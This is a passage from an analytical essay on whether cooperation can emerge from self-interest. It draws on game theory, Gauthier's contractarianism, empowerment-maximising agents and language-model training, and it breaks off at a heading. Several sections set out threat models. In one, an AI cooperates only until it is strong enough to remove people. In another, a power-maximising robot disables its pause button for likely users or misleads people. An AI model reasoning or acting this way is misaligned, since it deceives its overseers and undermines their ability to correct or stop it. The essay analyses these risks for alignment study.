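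Refusing this year: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Helping is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5.

| Weight on next year | Helping every year | Refusing, then no help from either side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |

So two selfish farmers can help each other for life if they care enough about the future, but they may never start. Two farmers who both refuse will keep refusing, because neither gains by being the only one to help. Game theorists have proved that the repeated game has stable outcomes at every level of cooperation, from none to complete.

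Cooperation is harder to sustain when the end date is known. If the farmers know that they will be neighbours for exactly ten years, neither can retaliate after the tenth, so both will refuse to cooperate that year. Nothing they do in the ninth year can change that, so they will refuse then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Cooperation fails even without an exact date if both can work out when the chance of further dealings will become too small to matter and stay that way. An AI that could predict when it would stop needing people might reason like this decades ahead.

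In practice, people who play long games of known length usually cooperate until the last few rounds. One explanation is that a player who thinks the other might reciprocate has a reason to cooperate until near the end. An AI dealing with people who do reciprocate would have the same reason to cooperate, but only until near the end.

### Axelrod's tournaments

In a test of these ideas, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to write computer programs that would play the repeated game. Each program played hundreds of rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and an opponent that moved at random. The winner, tit for tat, was the simplest program submitted. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Axelrod then held a larger tournament with 62 entries, whose designers had all seen the earlier results, and tit for tat won again.

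Axelrod says on his *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site* that he went on to show how cooperation based on reciprocity can emerge in "a population of egoists" from a small cluster of reciprocators. The farmers' payoffs show how small the cluster can be. With a weight of 0.9, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each and two constant defectors earn 10 each. A tit-for-tat player who meets a defector loses the first round and earns 9 in total. When almost everyone defects, a defector earns about 10. A tit-for-tat player who meets another tit-for-tat player in a share p of its dealings earns 30p + 9(1 − p), which is more than 10 when p exceeds 1/21, or just under 5%.

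Axelrod thought tit for tat did well because it never defects first, punishes defection, forgives quickly and is easy to understand. He called programs that never defect first "nice", and the eight nice programs in his first tournament took the top eight places. The word describes only how the programs played, since none of them had any concern for its opponent.

Tit for tat later did less well, finishing fourteenth out of fifty in a tournament closely modelled on Axelrod's and held about twenty years after his book. The winning program played tit for tat for six rounds to identify its opponent, then switched to whatever strategy would score best against that opponent. It missed the chance to exploit players that always cooperate, because this method couldn't distinguish them from other nice players. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it won only because its designer had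 guessed correctly that few entrants would always cooperate. Whether reciprocity or exploitation scores better thus depends on the population of players, and an AI would have to find out which kind of population it was in.

### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

In *Morals by agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from self-interest. When everyone directly pursues their own advantage, the result is often worse for all of them than another they could have reached. Gauthier concluded that rational people would agree to moral rules that restrain everybody.

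They would still be tempted to break the rules once others had kept them. Gauthier's solution, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, was that people would choose to become "constrained maximisers", who keep their agreements with others of the same kind even when they would gain by cheating. This is in their interest if others can tell roughly what kind of person they are and prefer to deal with those they can trust. Unlike the farmers' threat, this solution can work between people who meet only once.

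How well constrained maximisation works depends on how easily people can tell who will cheat. Suppose half the people in a town are constrained maximisers and half cheat whenever they would gain by it. They meet in random pairs and play the farmers' game once. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other 80% of the time and otherwise both defect, while a cheat fools a constrained maximiser 20% of the time. On average, constrained maximisers earn 1.7 and cheats earn 1.4. If cheats succeed half the time instead, they do better, earning 2 while constrained maximisers earn 1.55.

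Gauthier's solution might suit software better than people, because one program can read another. The philosopher Peter Danielson wrote programs that did this, including one approximating a constrained maximiser, which cooperated with copies of itself and defected against programs that always defect. If people could inspect an AI's goals as easily, the AI would have a reason to become trustworthy, like the agent Bostrom described that adopts promise-keeping as a final goal to attract partners. But if an AI could read people far better than they could read it, it would be like the cheats who succeed half the time.

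Critics also doubt that Gauthier's theory rests on self-interest alone. Jean Hampton argued against Thomas Hobbes's version of the social contract that if people were too selfish to cooperate before the agreement, the same selfishness should make them break it afterwards. This objection applies to Gauthier's theory too, and Michael Moehler argues that Gauthier avoids it only by building morality into his account of practical reason.

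Gauthier revised the theory in 2013. He now held that rational people don't leave any joint gains unclaimed, and that they divide the gains so that whoever gets the smallest proportion of their possible gain gets as large a proportion as possible. If one farmer could gain at most 10 from working together and the other at most 40, rational farmers would prefer a split of 5 and 20, which gives each half of their possible gain, to a split of 6 and 12, which gives the first 60% and the second 30%. Gauthier denied that this adds any motive beyond self-interest. But an AI built to maximise its own score would choose the 6 if it were the first farmer, so a designer who wanted it to follow Gauthier's rule would have to build the rule in.

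The terms of any such bargain also depend on where the parties start. John Rawls warned that without limits on the starting point, bargaining would distribute goods "to each according to his threat advantage". Gauthier therefore required that nobody enter the bargain with advantages gained by making others worse off. A party strong enough to ignore this requirement might have no selfish reason to accept it.

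### When removing the other side pays

The threat keeps the farmers cooperating only if the injured farmer is still there to carry it out. The following variant, which is invented and not a result from the game-theory literature, illustrates what happens otherwise.

One farmer can now drive his neighbour out. In the year he does it, he gets 5, the same payoff as refusing to help a neighbour who had helped him. After that he farms both fields alone and gets V every year, with nobody left to retaliate. His total is 5 + δV/(1 − δ), or 5 + 9V if δ is 0.9.

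| What the farmer does, with a weight of 0.9 | Total |
|---|---|
| Helps every year | 30 |
| Refuses once and faces retaliation | 14 |
| Removes his neighbour, V = 2 | 23 |
| Removes his neighbour, V = 4 | 41 |

Removal becomes the better option for him when V exceeds 2.78. V might be 2 if he struggles to manage the land alone, and 4 once he has bought a harvesting machine. The machine changes the result even though he is no less patient or more hostile than before.

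Caring more about the future favours cooperation only up to a point. If he gives the future a weight δ of at least 0.5, removing his neighbour becomes the better choice once V exceeds 5 − 2/δ. This threshold rises from 1 at δ = 0.5 towards 3 as δ approaches 1. When V is 3 or more, he gains this year and loses nothing later, so he removes his neighbour however patient he is. A far-sighted AI is therefore safer to deal with than a short-sighted one while it needs people, but not once it can do as well without them.

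The neighbour's strength matters too. Suppose an attempt to remove him succeeds with probability q, and if it fails, neither farmer ever helps the other again. With V at 4, the attempt is worth 14 + 27q on average, so it beats 30 only if the chance of success is above 59%. Two evenly matched farmers might live in peace even though each would be better off without the other. But if one of them is steadily getting stronger, he can be a perfect neighbour until his chances pass 59%. His good conduct until then would be genuine cooperation, but the neighbour could infer little from it about what would happen later.

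### Pendulums and flocks

The farmers' payoffs came from a table that someone wrote. Researchers have also studied how agents affect one another when each maximises its own options.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani, Nemenman and Tiomkin, April 2026) extends empowerment, a measure of an agent's control over what it will later sense, to agents that interfere with each other. It treats each agent's actions as a signal to that agent's future sensors, and other agents' actions as noise. In the simplest case, with one action and one sensor, empowerment is ½ log₂(1 + S/N), where S is the strength of the agent's own influence and N is the noise. With S at 15 and N at 1, the agent has 2 bits of empowerment. If a more active neighbour raises the noise to 5, the agent has only 1 bit, so it can gain empowerment just by making its neighbours less active.

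The first simulation had two pendulums, each with a motor at its hinge, joined at their tips by an elastic tendon. Each agent sensed the angle of its own pendulum and looked 1.3 seconds ahead. A pendulum balanced upright has high empowerment because a small push can send it far to either side, but the other pendulum can drag it down through the tendon.

When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to rise and stay up while holding the weaker one down. When the motors were of similar strength, both pendulums could rise together. Both then had high empowerment, though each usually had less than a strong pendulum that dominated a weak one. An agent that could weaken its partner would therefore often have a reason to do so, but the motors' strengths were fixed in this simulation.

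The similar pendulums rose together because the mechanics happened to allow it, not for the farmers' reason. When choosing a move, each agent assumed that the other would do nothing, so neither could promise help or threaten retaliation.

The researchers then had the right-hand agent maximise the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own, and changed nothing else. The left-hand pendulum reached the upright position across a much wider range of motor strengths, including some at which it could not have risen by itself. A stronger motor in the right-hand agent had previously threatened its partner, but now it let even weaker partners rise.

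The second experiment used a flock of 125 agents moving at constant speed. A built-in rule turned each agent towards the direction of its neighbours, and each agent could also steer. When the rule acted alone, the whole flock soon headed the same way, and the agents' average empowerment fell because each had lost most of its control over its direction. When every agent steered to maximise its own empowerment, the flock separated into two streams moving in opposite directions.

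Shah and colleagues also had 99 agents in a flock of 100 act to increase the empowerment of a single leader. The 99 lined up with one another while the leader moved against them. The leader gained empowerment because the others gave up their own freedom of direction.

A similar objective had produced almost the opposite flock seven years earlier. In *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, Charlesworth and Turner (2019) gave each agent 40 visual sensors that each registered whether other agents filled more than half of its part of the view. At every step, an agent could go straight at one of three speeds or turn 15 degrees left or right. It looked four steps ahead, assumed that the others would fly straight, and counted the different views it could reach after each of its five possible moves. It then made the move with the highest count.

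Fifty of these agents formed a tight group and flew in nearly the same direction. On a scale where 1 means perfect alignment, they scored about 0.98, within 1% of a typical flock of starlings. The agents were seeking variety in what they could see in the future, and from a close, orderly formation each could reach many different positions among its neighbours and so many different views. An agent far from the others would have seen nothing whatever it did, so all its futures would have counted as one.

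The agents also rarely collided, although no force pushed them apart. The designers had discouraged collisions by having each agent stop counting views along a path once it hit another agent. Agents that began far apart or facing different ways split into separate groups instead of forming one flock, because they couldn't look far enough ahead to find the orderly formation.

The result shows that agents can have a selfish reason to stay together, and a University of Warwick press release presented it as a clue to how social cooperation emerges in animals. But each agent needed the others only as things to look at, and no agent in the flock gave anything up to help another.

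What an agent senses probably explains much of the difference between the two flocks. The agents in the 2026 study sensed their own direction, so neighbours who pulled them into line were a hindrance. Charlesworth and Turner's agents sensed their neighbours, so having others nearby was useful. The experiments also differed in how the agents moved and whether a rule aligned them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sensing. It still shows that we can't predict how an agent will treat its neighbours just from knowing that it maximises its own options.

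### A partner who cannot repay

In Yoshida and Man's food-sharing simulation, the possessor's partner could not return a favour or punish a refusal, because the partner could not take any actions. As described earlier, the possessor shared food when half of the partner's energy shortfall counted as its own, but not when it only saw the partner's energy level.

When only its own energy counted, the agent holding the food gained nothing by passing it, whether or not it could see that its partner was hungry. The researchers assigned each agent a penalty of about 3.00 for low energy and about 0.05 for high energy, a difference of roughly 2.94. An agent that ate was certain to have high energy. If its energy was already high and it passed the food instead, it ran a 10% risk of dropping to low, which added an expected penalty of 0.29.

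When the possessor counted its partner's energy at half weight, feeding a hungry partner brought a benefit of 1.47 and a loss of 0.29, so a well-fed possessor did better by sharing. If both were hungry, eating brought a benefit of 2.94 and passing the food only 1.47, so the possessor did better by feeding itself first. In a calculation that looks one step ahead, any weight above 0.1 would have been enough to make a well-fed possessor share. When the possessor gave weight to its partner's energy but couldn't see how much energy the partner had, it passed food so often that the partner got more than it needed.

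Yoshida and Man repeated the test in a harder world, where the food lay at one end of a row of five squares and the partner was trapped at the other. The possessor could not see the partner's energy directly. Both agents displayed their energy through "expressions" that followed the same fixed rule, so the possessor could learn to read its own expression and apply this to its partner's. A partner that started at its ideal energy level and was never fed would have lasted about 333 steps. Pairs in which the possessor could perceive the partner's state but had no stake in it lasted between 295 and 368 steps on average, which suggests that the partner got almost no food. When the possessor also had a stake in the partner's state and had learned to read it, the pairs lasted between 2,600 and 2,800 steps.

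This way of reading others relies on their bodies working like one's own. An AI couldn't safely assume that about people, so someone would have to give it another way to tell how they are doing.

In a third world, both agents could walk around and share food, and either might have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. Each therefore had a selfish reason to keep the other alive and mobile, but without coupling they didn't learn to help each other. The selfish reason was weak. The risk of an accident was 0.05% per step, and the agents discounted the future by 1% per step, so they gave most weight to roughly the next hundred steps, in which the chance of an accident was only about 5%. Agents that discounted the future less might have learned to help.

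Yoshida and Man conclude that prosocial behaviour requires at least an internalised motivation for the well-being of others. This is too strong as a general claim, because an agent playing tit for tat benefits its partners without any such motivation. The claim is much more convincing for partners who can't return help or retaliate, because reciprocity gives an agent no reason to help them.

### A value or a strategy

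Reciprocity protected the farmers because they kept meeting, neither could easily overpower the other, and each gained more from a living neighbour than from an empty farm. An AI might deal with people every day but be much stronger than they are and no longer need their work, in which case the last two conditions would not hold. Coupling worked without these conditions because the partner's hunger was part of the possessor's objective.

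Two of Danielson's programs show how hard it can be to tell a cooperative value from a cooperative strategy. One is the constrained maximiser, and the other, which he called a reciprocal cooperator, cooperates only with players whose cooperation depends on its own. The two programs do equally well against each other, against copies of themselves and against constant defectors. But when they meet a player that would cooperate whatever they did, the constrained maximiser cooperates and gets 3, while the reciprocal cooperator exploits that player by defecting and gets 5. A developer who tested both programs only against partners able to retaliate would see no difference between them.

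Moral theories based on mutual advantage have a similar problem with people who have little to offer or threaten. They imply that it is irrational to treat truly powerless people as equals, and that severely disabled people and animals may have no claim to justice. Defenders reply that many disabled people contribute, or could with some support, and that everyone gains from insurance against becoming disabled. Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis add that people who depend on others can contribute by helping to build trust. These replies work best among people of roughly similar abilities, and less well for an AI that will never need human care and can enforce its agreements without trust.

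Andrew Cohen suggests another way to protect the powerless. Suppose Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she accepts that she has duties to his dog, Rosko. If Jane agrees, Bob's bargaining power protects Rosko, who has nothing to bargain with himself. People with something to offer an AI could likewise insist that it treat everyone decently. That protection would last while they had bargaining power and cared enough to use it for others.

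Even where the powerless are safe, concern for them may not be the reason. Nicholas Southwood objects that contractarian morality gives a wrongdoer no reason to feel remorse, only annoyance at having acted irrationally. Gauthier replies that people who live by fair agreements develop a different moral psychology. On this view, someone who has learned to cooperate loses the disposition to cheat and comes to value what began as a strategy. Critics of contractarianism have often questioned this hope that care for others might persist after the benefit has gone. If care did persist in an AI, the cause would be how the AI learns, because an objective that rewards only the AI's own payoff gives it no reason to keep a habit that no longer benefits it.

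Hampton thought that agents who valued one another only for the benefits of cooperation probably couldn't keep their agreements, and that they would need some natural inclination to morality. Axelrod's programs cooperated for hundreds of rounds without one, which seems to count against her, but tit for tat can't reconsider its strategy during a game. An agent that recalculates its best move at every step can change its strategy, so it might notice the year in which V passes 2.78.

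## Does the choice of whose options count, and how, specify values after all?

The food-sharing agent in Yoshida and Man's simulation helped its partner because the researchers had chosen whose energy would count in its reward, and how much. Before an AI can maximise people's empowerment, someone must likewise decide which people count, how to combine their options into one number, how far ahead to look, and which features of the world the options concern. If these are moral decisions, the objective does specify values, as parameters instead of rules.

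### The person who shares the room

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Claire Yang and her colleagues tested what happens when designers count only one person's options. A simulated user and bystander share a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. Each walks towards a goal square, scores a point on reaching it and gets a new goal elsewhere. An assistant moves the boxes and learns to maximise the user's effective empowerment. Nothing in its reward refers to the bystander.

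To measure harm, the researchers add up the bystander's effective empowerment over a 50-step episode, giving later steps slightly less weight. They do this once with the trained assistant and once with an assistant that acts at random. If the total is lower with the trained assistant, that assistant has disempowered the bystander. For example, if four moves would have taken her to four different squares, but the trained assistant has boxed her in so that all four leave her on the same square, she has lost 2 bits of empowerment at that step.

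The paper proves a theorem about when such losses must add up. It concerns acts that leave the user with more empowerment than the random assistant would and the bystander with less. The trained assistant may choose these acts more often than the random one does, and the bystander loses some empowerment with each extra act. She ends up worse off overall if these losses exceed whatever she gains from the other differences in the assistant's behaviour. For example, if she loses at least 0.2 bits from each of ten extra acts, she loses at least 2 bits in total, which is more than gains of up to 1.5 bits elsewhere can offset. The proof is little more than this addition. The theorem shows that an assistant can do harm without aiming to, but only experiments can show how often its conditions hold.

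The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four ability levels. They also trained assistants with a second objective, inferring the user's goal and helping her reach it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
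| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 27% to 96%, but the 96% comes from goal inference. With empowerment the range is 27% to 56%. (The caption of the paper's own table says that the assistant disempowers the "user", where the text means the bystander.)

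When the assistant had to stand next to a box to move it, the two objectives did about equally badly, and chance could easily explain the differences of five or six points. The gap became large once the assistant could move any box. This extra ability made the empowerment assistant less harmful, and the researchers suspect it did so by giving the assistant more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

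The result for freezing seems to depend on how the assistant modelled the bystander. When it estimated the user's empowerment, it assumed that the bystander would move at random. The researchers think it had already allowed for her movements, so it had little reason to stop them, while the goal-inferring assistant treated them as interference. If they are right, a designer who replaced this random bystander with a more realistic one who walks straight across the user's path might get a worse result.

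Some of the harm was easy to see. In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them pushed some towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode while she kept trying to reach it. In another, the assistant arranged the boxes to leave one narrow gap, then stood in it.

A third layout is harder to judge. The bystander began shut in a corner by a box, and the assistant left the box there because freeing her never helped the user. The researchers count this as disempowerment because an assistant that moved boxes at random would sometimes have let her out. Compared with having no assistant at all, she lost nothing. By choosing the random assistant as the comparison, the researchers treated leaving someone trapped as a harm, which is a moral judgment.

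The choice of sensors also mattered. To estimate a person's empowerment, the researchers tried each of her possible moves, let everyone wander for two more steps and recorded which square she ended up on. This measure would not detect any harm to a bystander if an assistant locked away her medicine but left her free to walk about.

The percentages don't estimate how often real assistants would harm people. The program that generated the layouts put boxes beside the user's starting square, so she tended to need help from the start, and the grid was so small that helping her could crowd someone else. Real people would complain, but the bystanders followed fixed pathfinding rules and never changed their behaviour in response to the assistant.

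### Adding the bystander's options

One remedy is to count the bystander's empowerment as well. Yang and her colleagues tried this in a preliminary test on a separate set of 110 layouts, in which each person had to pick up a key before entering a goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of the 110, a much higher rate than in the main experiment.

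The researchers then trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment. This assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the others. The bystander earned more reward, but the user earned less. The researchers weighted the two people equally but acknowledge that there is "no ground truth as to who to prioritize". They also point out that the assistant would have to know what every bystander can do, which may be unrealistic in a crowd.

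Giving each person equal weight still leaves open what quantity to add up. Suppose an assistant can set a gate in one of two positions. In the first, the user can reach eight places and the bystander one. In the second, the user can reach four and the bystander three.

| How the assistant combines their options | First position | Second position |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the number of places | 9 | 7 |
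| Adds the bits | 3 | 3.58 |
| Adds the bits, with the bystander at half weight | 3 | 2.79 |

The assistant chooses the second position only if it adds bits and gives both people full weight. A designer who adds bits has already taken a position on equality, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the numbers of places, which favours an even spread. The method can look neutral because empowerment is already measured in bits. The number of bystanders also matters, since with ten of them at full weight, the user who bought the assistant would have only one eleventh of the total weight.

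### A formula for everyone's power

Heitzig and Potham (2025) make these choices explicitly in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They want an AI to look after the power of a whole population, and they state the properties they want each part of their formula to have before choosing it.

They begin with possible goals. A goal is any condition that a person might want the world to meet, such as her being in a certain town. The robot doesn't guess which goals she actually has. For each possible goal it estimates V, the chance that she would reach it if she tried, with a discount for delay. The estimate allows for her habits and mistakes, for what she expects of other people, and for what the robot itself will do. Her power in bits is

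W = log₂ (V₁^ζ + V₂^ζ + …)

with one term for every possible goal. If she can reach any of k goals for certain, W is log₂ k.

The exponent ζ (zeta) sets how much more a reliable option counts than an unreliable one. Suppose two buses leave a woman's village, and each always goes to its own town. She can reach two towns for certain, so she has 1 bit. Now suppose there are four towns, and each bus is equally likely to go to either of two. She can then reach any town she wants half the time. If ζ is 1, the sum is 4 × ½ = 2 and she still has 1 bit. If ζ is 2, the value Heitzig and Potham use, the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1 and she has 0 bits.

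The next step combines people. Let X be the sum inside the logarithm, which is roughly the number of options a person has. Each person adds a penalty of 1/X^ξ, and the robot tries to keep the total low:

score at one moment = −(sum of everyone's 1/X^ξ)^η

Heitzig and Potham set ξ (xi) to 1. Someone with one option then adds 1 to the penalty, someone with two adds ½, and someone with a thousand adds 0.001, so the robot gains most by helping the people with the fewest options.

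They chose this value to protect a person's last real choice. Reducing her from two options to one adds ½ to the total penalty, while raising somebody else from two options to a million removes slightly less than ½. The robot therefore won't take her last choice to benefit one other person. But it will if doing so would take two others from two options to five each, because their penalties would fall by 2 × (½ − ⅕) = 0.6, which is more than the ½ added by her loss.

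*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a later paper by the same researchers, proves the general rule that when everyone starts with two options, the gains of k others can't outweigh the loss of one person's last choice as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. To protect that choice against the gains of a thousand others, a designer would have to set ξ to about 10. ξ therefore determines how many people have to gain before the robot may take away someone's last choice, and information theory gives no basis for choosing its value.

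Two more parameters deal with time. The first is the exponent η (eta), which Heitzig and Potham set at 1.1. It makes one very bad period count for more than two moderately bad ones, so the robot tries to keep people's power steady. The second is a discount factor of 0.99, which makes each step count 1% less than the one before. If a step is a year, people's power 70 years from now counts about half as much as their power today. If a step is a day, their power one year from now counts less than 3% as much.

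Finally, the robot picks its actions at random, with better-scoring actions more likely. In Heitzig and Potham's experiment, if one action has half the expected long-term penalty of another, the robot is 32 times as likely to pick it. They don't have the robot always take the best-scoring action because their formula surely misses some aspects of power, and a robot that relentlessly maximised the formula might drive those aspects very low, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found for goods that an objective leaves out.

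Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small grid where a locked door stood between a person and her goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way. This was encouraging, but the grid had only one person in it, so the experiment didn't test the part of the formula that weighs people against each other.

The later paper derives much of the formula from axioms and calls the numbers that remain "normative parameters". It has six:

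| Parameter | What a designer settles by choosing it |
|---|---|
| γ for people | How much a goal loses if it takes longer to reach |
| ζ | How much more reliable options count than unreliable ones |
| ξ | How far the least powerful come first |
| η | How much unevenness over time is acceptable |
| γ for the robot | How much later power counts compared with present power |
| ρ (rho) | How far the robot should avoid gambling with people's power |

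The axioms also carry moral commitments. One requires the result to stay the same if two people swap places. Many people would want this from a government, but it rules out a household robot that puts its owner's children first.

Another axiom requires scoring each moment separately. Suppose that each year one of two people has 4 bits of power and the other has none. The score is the same whether they swap places every year or the same person stays powerless for life. The paper describes an alternative that first combines each person's power over her lifetime and then compares the lifetimes, which could favour taking turns. The researchers preferred their own order mostly for practical reasons, including that it makes the robot's policy easier to compute.

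### Who and what is on the list

Both papers start from a fixed list of people and acknowledge that it could become hard to say who counts as human. The mathematics would work just as well if the list included dogs or digital minds, or left out some people.

The formula also makes it risky to leave the list vague. If two people have four options each, their penalties add up to ½. If a third person with four options is born, the total rises to ¾, so the world scores worse although nobody has lost anything. A robot that counted whoever was alive at the time would have a reason to prevent births, and its score would rise whenever someone died. Keeping the dead on the list, as people with almost no power, would make each death a heavy loss, but whoever wrote the list would still have to decide whether to include people not yet born.

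The list of possible goals raises a similar problem. Suppose a robot can either open a paint shop with 100 colours or build a road to ten villages. If the list contains a separate goal for each front-door colour, the shop is worth log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits and the road only log₂ 10 = 3.32. *A Fair Objective* warns that designers could distort or manipulate the result by splitting some goals more finely than others. It also considers treating every possible state of the world as a goal, but then the result depends on how finely the robot's model divides the world into states.

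### When people want fewer options

An objective could count everyone fairly and still measure the wrong thing, because people sometimes want to give up options. In Lunar Lander, Du and colleagues' copilot hovered when empowerment was weighted too heavily, even though the player wanted to give up options by landing. A protester who chains herself to a tree is a stronger case, because she wants to be unable to leave.

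Cannell replies that the game was too short. A real craft runs out of fuel, and its crew has years of life ahead after landing, so an AI that looked further ahead would land. Suppose hovering gives the pilot 4 bits a minute until the fuel runs out after ten minutes and the craft crashes, while being on the ground gives her 2 bits a minute for as long as she likes. An AI that looks ten minutes ahead would hover, because that gives 40 bits rather than 20. Over an hour, hovering until the crash gives 40 bits and landing at once gives 120, so Cannell is right that an AI looking that far ahead would land. But it would do best to hover until the fuel was almost gone and then land, for 40 + 100 = 140 bits, so it would keep the pilot in the air for ten minutes even if she wanted to go home early.

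He also thinks that much of what looks like using up power is exchanging one kind of power for another. Someone who pays for an evening with friends ends up with less money but stronger friendships. He accepts that this doesn't cover simple pleasures, such as an expensive meal that someone eats alone.

Decisions about death are the hardest case. Cannell accepts that an AI that maximised only a person's empowerment would never favour her giving up her life. He thinks a well-designed AI would prevent suicide anyway, because suffering causes it and the AI could relieve the suffering. Many people would agree with him but make an exception for someone with a terminal illness who asks for help to die. An AI that maximised only her empowerment would refuse, even though nobody had given it a rule about assisted dying.

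Heitzig and Potham's measure handles landing better because it takes account of what the robot will do. If a copilot never let the pilot land, she would have no chance of reaching any goal on the ground, which would lower her power. The robot therefore obeys in the end, though it may check first. Suppose a person gives or confirms the wrong order 10% of the time, and each step of delay takes 1% off the value of reaching her goal. If the robot obeys immediately, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.89. Asking her to confirm once raises this to 0.96, but asking a second time would lower it slightly, so the robot asks once.

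This calculation assumes a robot that cares only about the present. A patient robot has a further reason to wait, because an irreversible act ends the person's power to choose. Heitzig and Potham expect such a robot to ask more often. The pilot would still be able to land, but the robot might first ask her more questions than she wanted.

*A Fair Objective* suggests two ways to bring people's actual wishes back into the objective. In one, the robot starts with no idea of a person's goals, learns about them by watching her, and gives likelier goals more weight in the sum. Once it was nearly certain that the pilot wanted to land, giving up the alternatives would count as little loss. But the faster the robot learned, the more it would resemble an assistant that relies on inferring goals, with the same risk of inferring the wrong one.

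In the other, the AI serves its user's wishes and treats human power only as a limit, so it may do anything that isn't expected to reduce people's power in the long run. Taken strictly, this limit would forbid a lone pilot from landing if she had fewer options on the ground.

### What designers would still have to add

A robot that maximises people's power already has a reason to make and keep some commitments of its own. For example, it might label its buttons and always do what the label says, because people can plan better when they know how it will react. But its objective would favour letting the protester get free at any moment, which would largely defeat her commitment, because she could then leave whenever the police asked her to. A designer who wanted the robot to respect her decision would have to add that requirement.

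The same is true of honesty. Heitzig and Potham expect that the robot might mislead people about one another if false beliefs helped them coordinate. They suggest an extra penalty for this, which would add a value by hand.

People's control of the robot is also conditional. The robot would generally disable a button that destroyed it but leave a pause button working, since a pause deprives people of its help only for a while. In the later paper's example, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot leaves the pause button working only if the chance that she will press it at any step is below about one in eleven, so it would disable the button for the people most likely to use it.

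Wellbeing enters the formula only through what people can do. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies real conversations between people and AI assistants, defines empowerment in a way closer to what many people would mean by it. By this definition, a person is empowered when she acts in line with her own values, and the outcome matters rather than her capacities. An assistant might, without her noticing, pressure her into the view that economic needs should override environmental protection. She could still do everything she could before, so a count of her options would not fall. The paper also describes someone who loses a skill without losing empowerment by its definition, though a count of that person's options could fall. Someone has to choose between these definitions before an AI can maximise either.

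### Six numbers or a whole morality

Defenders of empowerment can admit that their parameters are value choices but argue that they have made the problem much smaller. People would need to agree on a handful of numbers and two lists, rather than on a full morality covering marriage, religion, property, death and many other disputed matters. Anyone who objected could identify the number she thought was wrong, change it and see what the robot would do differently. People with very different ideas of a good life might well agree that a robot should prefer reliable options and protect people who have the fewest options.

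This reply is good where the exact numbers hardly matter. With almost any settings, the robot in Heitzig and Potham's grid would unlock the door, because nobody loses by it. The reply is weaker where people's interests conflict. Suppose two planners differ only in how much they discount future power, one by 0.1% a year and the other by 2%. The first gives people a century from now 90% of the weight of people today, and the second gives them 13%, so they could easily disagree about whether a robot should drain an aquifer that would otherwise last for generations.

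The reply also omits much of what the designers must supply. To estimate what a person could achieve, Heitzig and Potham's robot needs a model of her habits, her mistakes and the social norms she expects others to follow. A designer who assumed that women in some town would never go out alone at night could build a robot that placed little value on lighting the streets for them.

Compactness also has a drawback, because a single error can affect many kinds of decisions. If a designer writes a long list of rules and gets the one about inheritance wrong, the robot will make mistakes about inheritance, but if she sets ξ too low, the robot will take away weak people's last choices wherever enough others stand to gain.

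## What language models trained on one objective show

Heitzig and Potham had to choose six numbers and two lists before their robot could maximise its objective, but the objective behind today's language models seems to need no such choices. A developer trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and the objective includes no terms for people, harm or duty. Yet the model can often correctly classify feeding a neighbour's dog expired meat as wrong. Next-word prediction is therefore the best apparent example of values emerging without anyone specifying them.

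The case for emergence rests on base models, which have been trained on only one objective. Companies turn base models into chatbots with further training, which usually relies on human ratings or written principles, both of which specify values explicitly. A chatbot's good manners are therefore weak evidence of emergence. A base model's correct moral judgements are better evidence, but they show that the model knows about morality rather than that it cares, since an ethics professor who never felt bound by her own advice would make the same judgements.

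### What next-word prediction rewards

For each word in the text, training penalises a model by log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave to that word. Suppose the words "Robbing a friend is" appear many times, followed by "wrong" 90% of the time and by "clever" 10% of the time. A model that gives the two words those probabilities has an average penalty of 0.47 bits, the lowest possible. A model that swaps them averages 3 bits. If the text had called robbery clever 90% of the time and wrong 10% of the time, the two scores would be reversed, and the same objective would train a model to praise robbery.

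Next-word prediction may still explain why a model understands morality at all. To predict how a quarrel in a novel will continue, a model has to keep track of what each person wants and what would hurt them. The particular morality it expresses would then come from the text it was trained on.

An experiment could test whether a model's moral outlook comes from its training text by changing only the text and keeping the objective, model size and training method fixed. If the outlook changed with the text, the text would be its source. If models trained on very different text all reached the same outlook, something else would have to explain the agreement, perhaps the ability of good reasoners to discover moral truths.

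Questioning a finished chatbot is a poor way to test whether prosocial values can emerge from a single objective. A researcher could invent a planet where cruelty is legal, profitable and secret, and tell the chatbot to reason without any ethical assumptions. The story removes the usual incentives to be good, but the chatbot has still read what people think about cruelty. Similarly, *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out that telling a modern model to act as if its knowledge ended long ago doesn't reliably remove what it learned about later events.

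### Models that have read only old books

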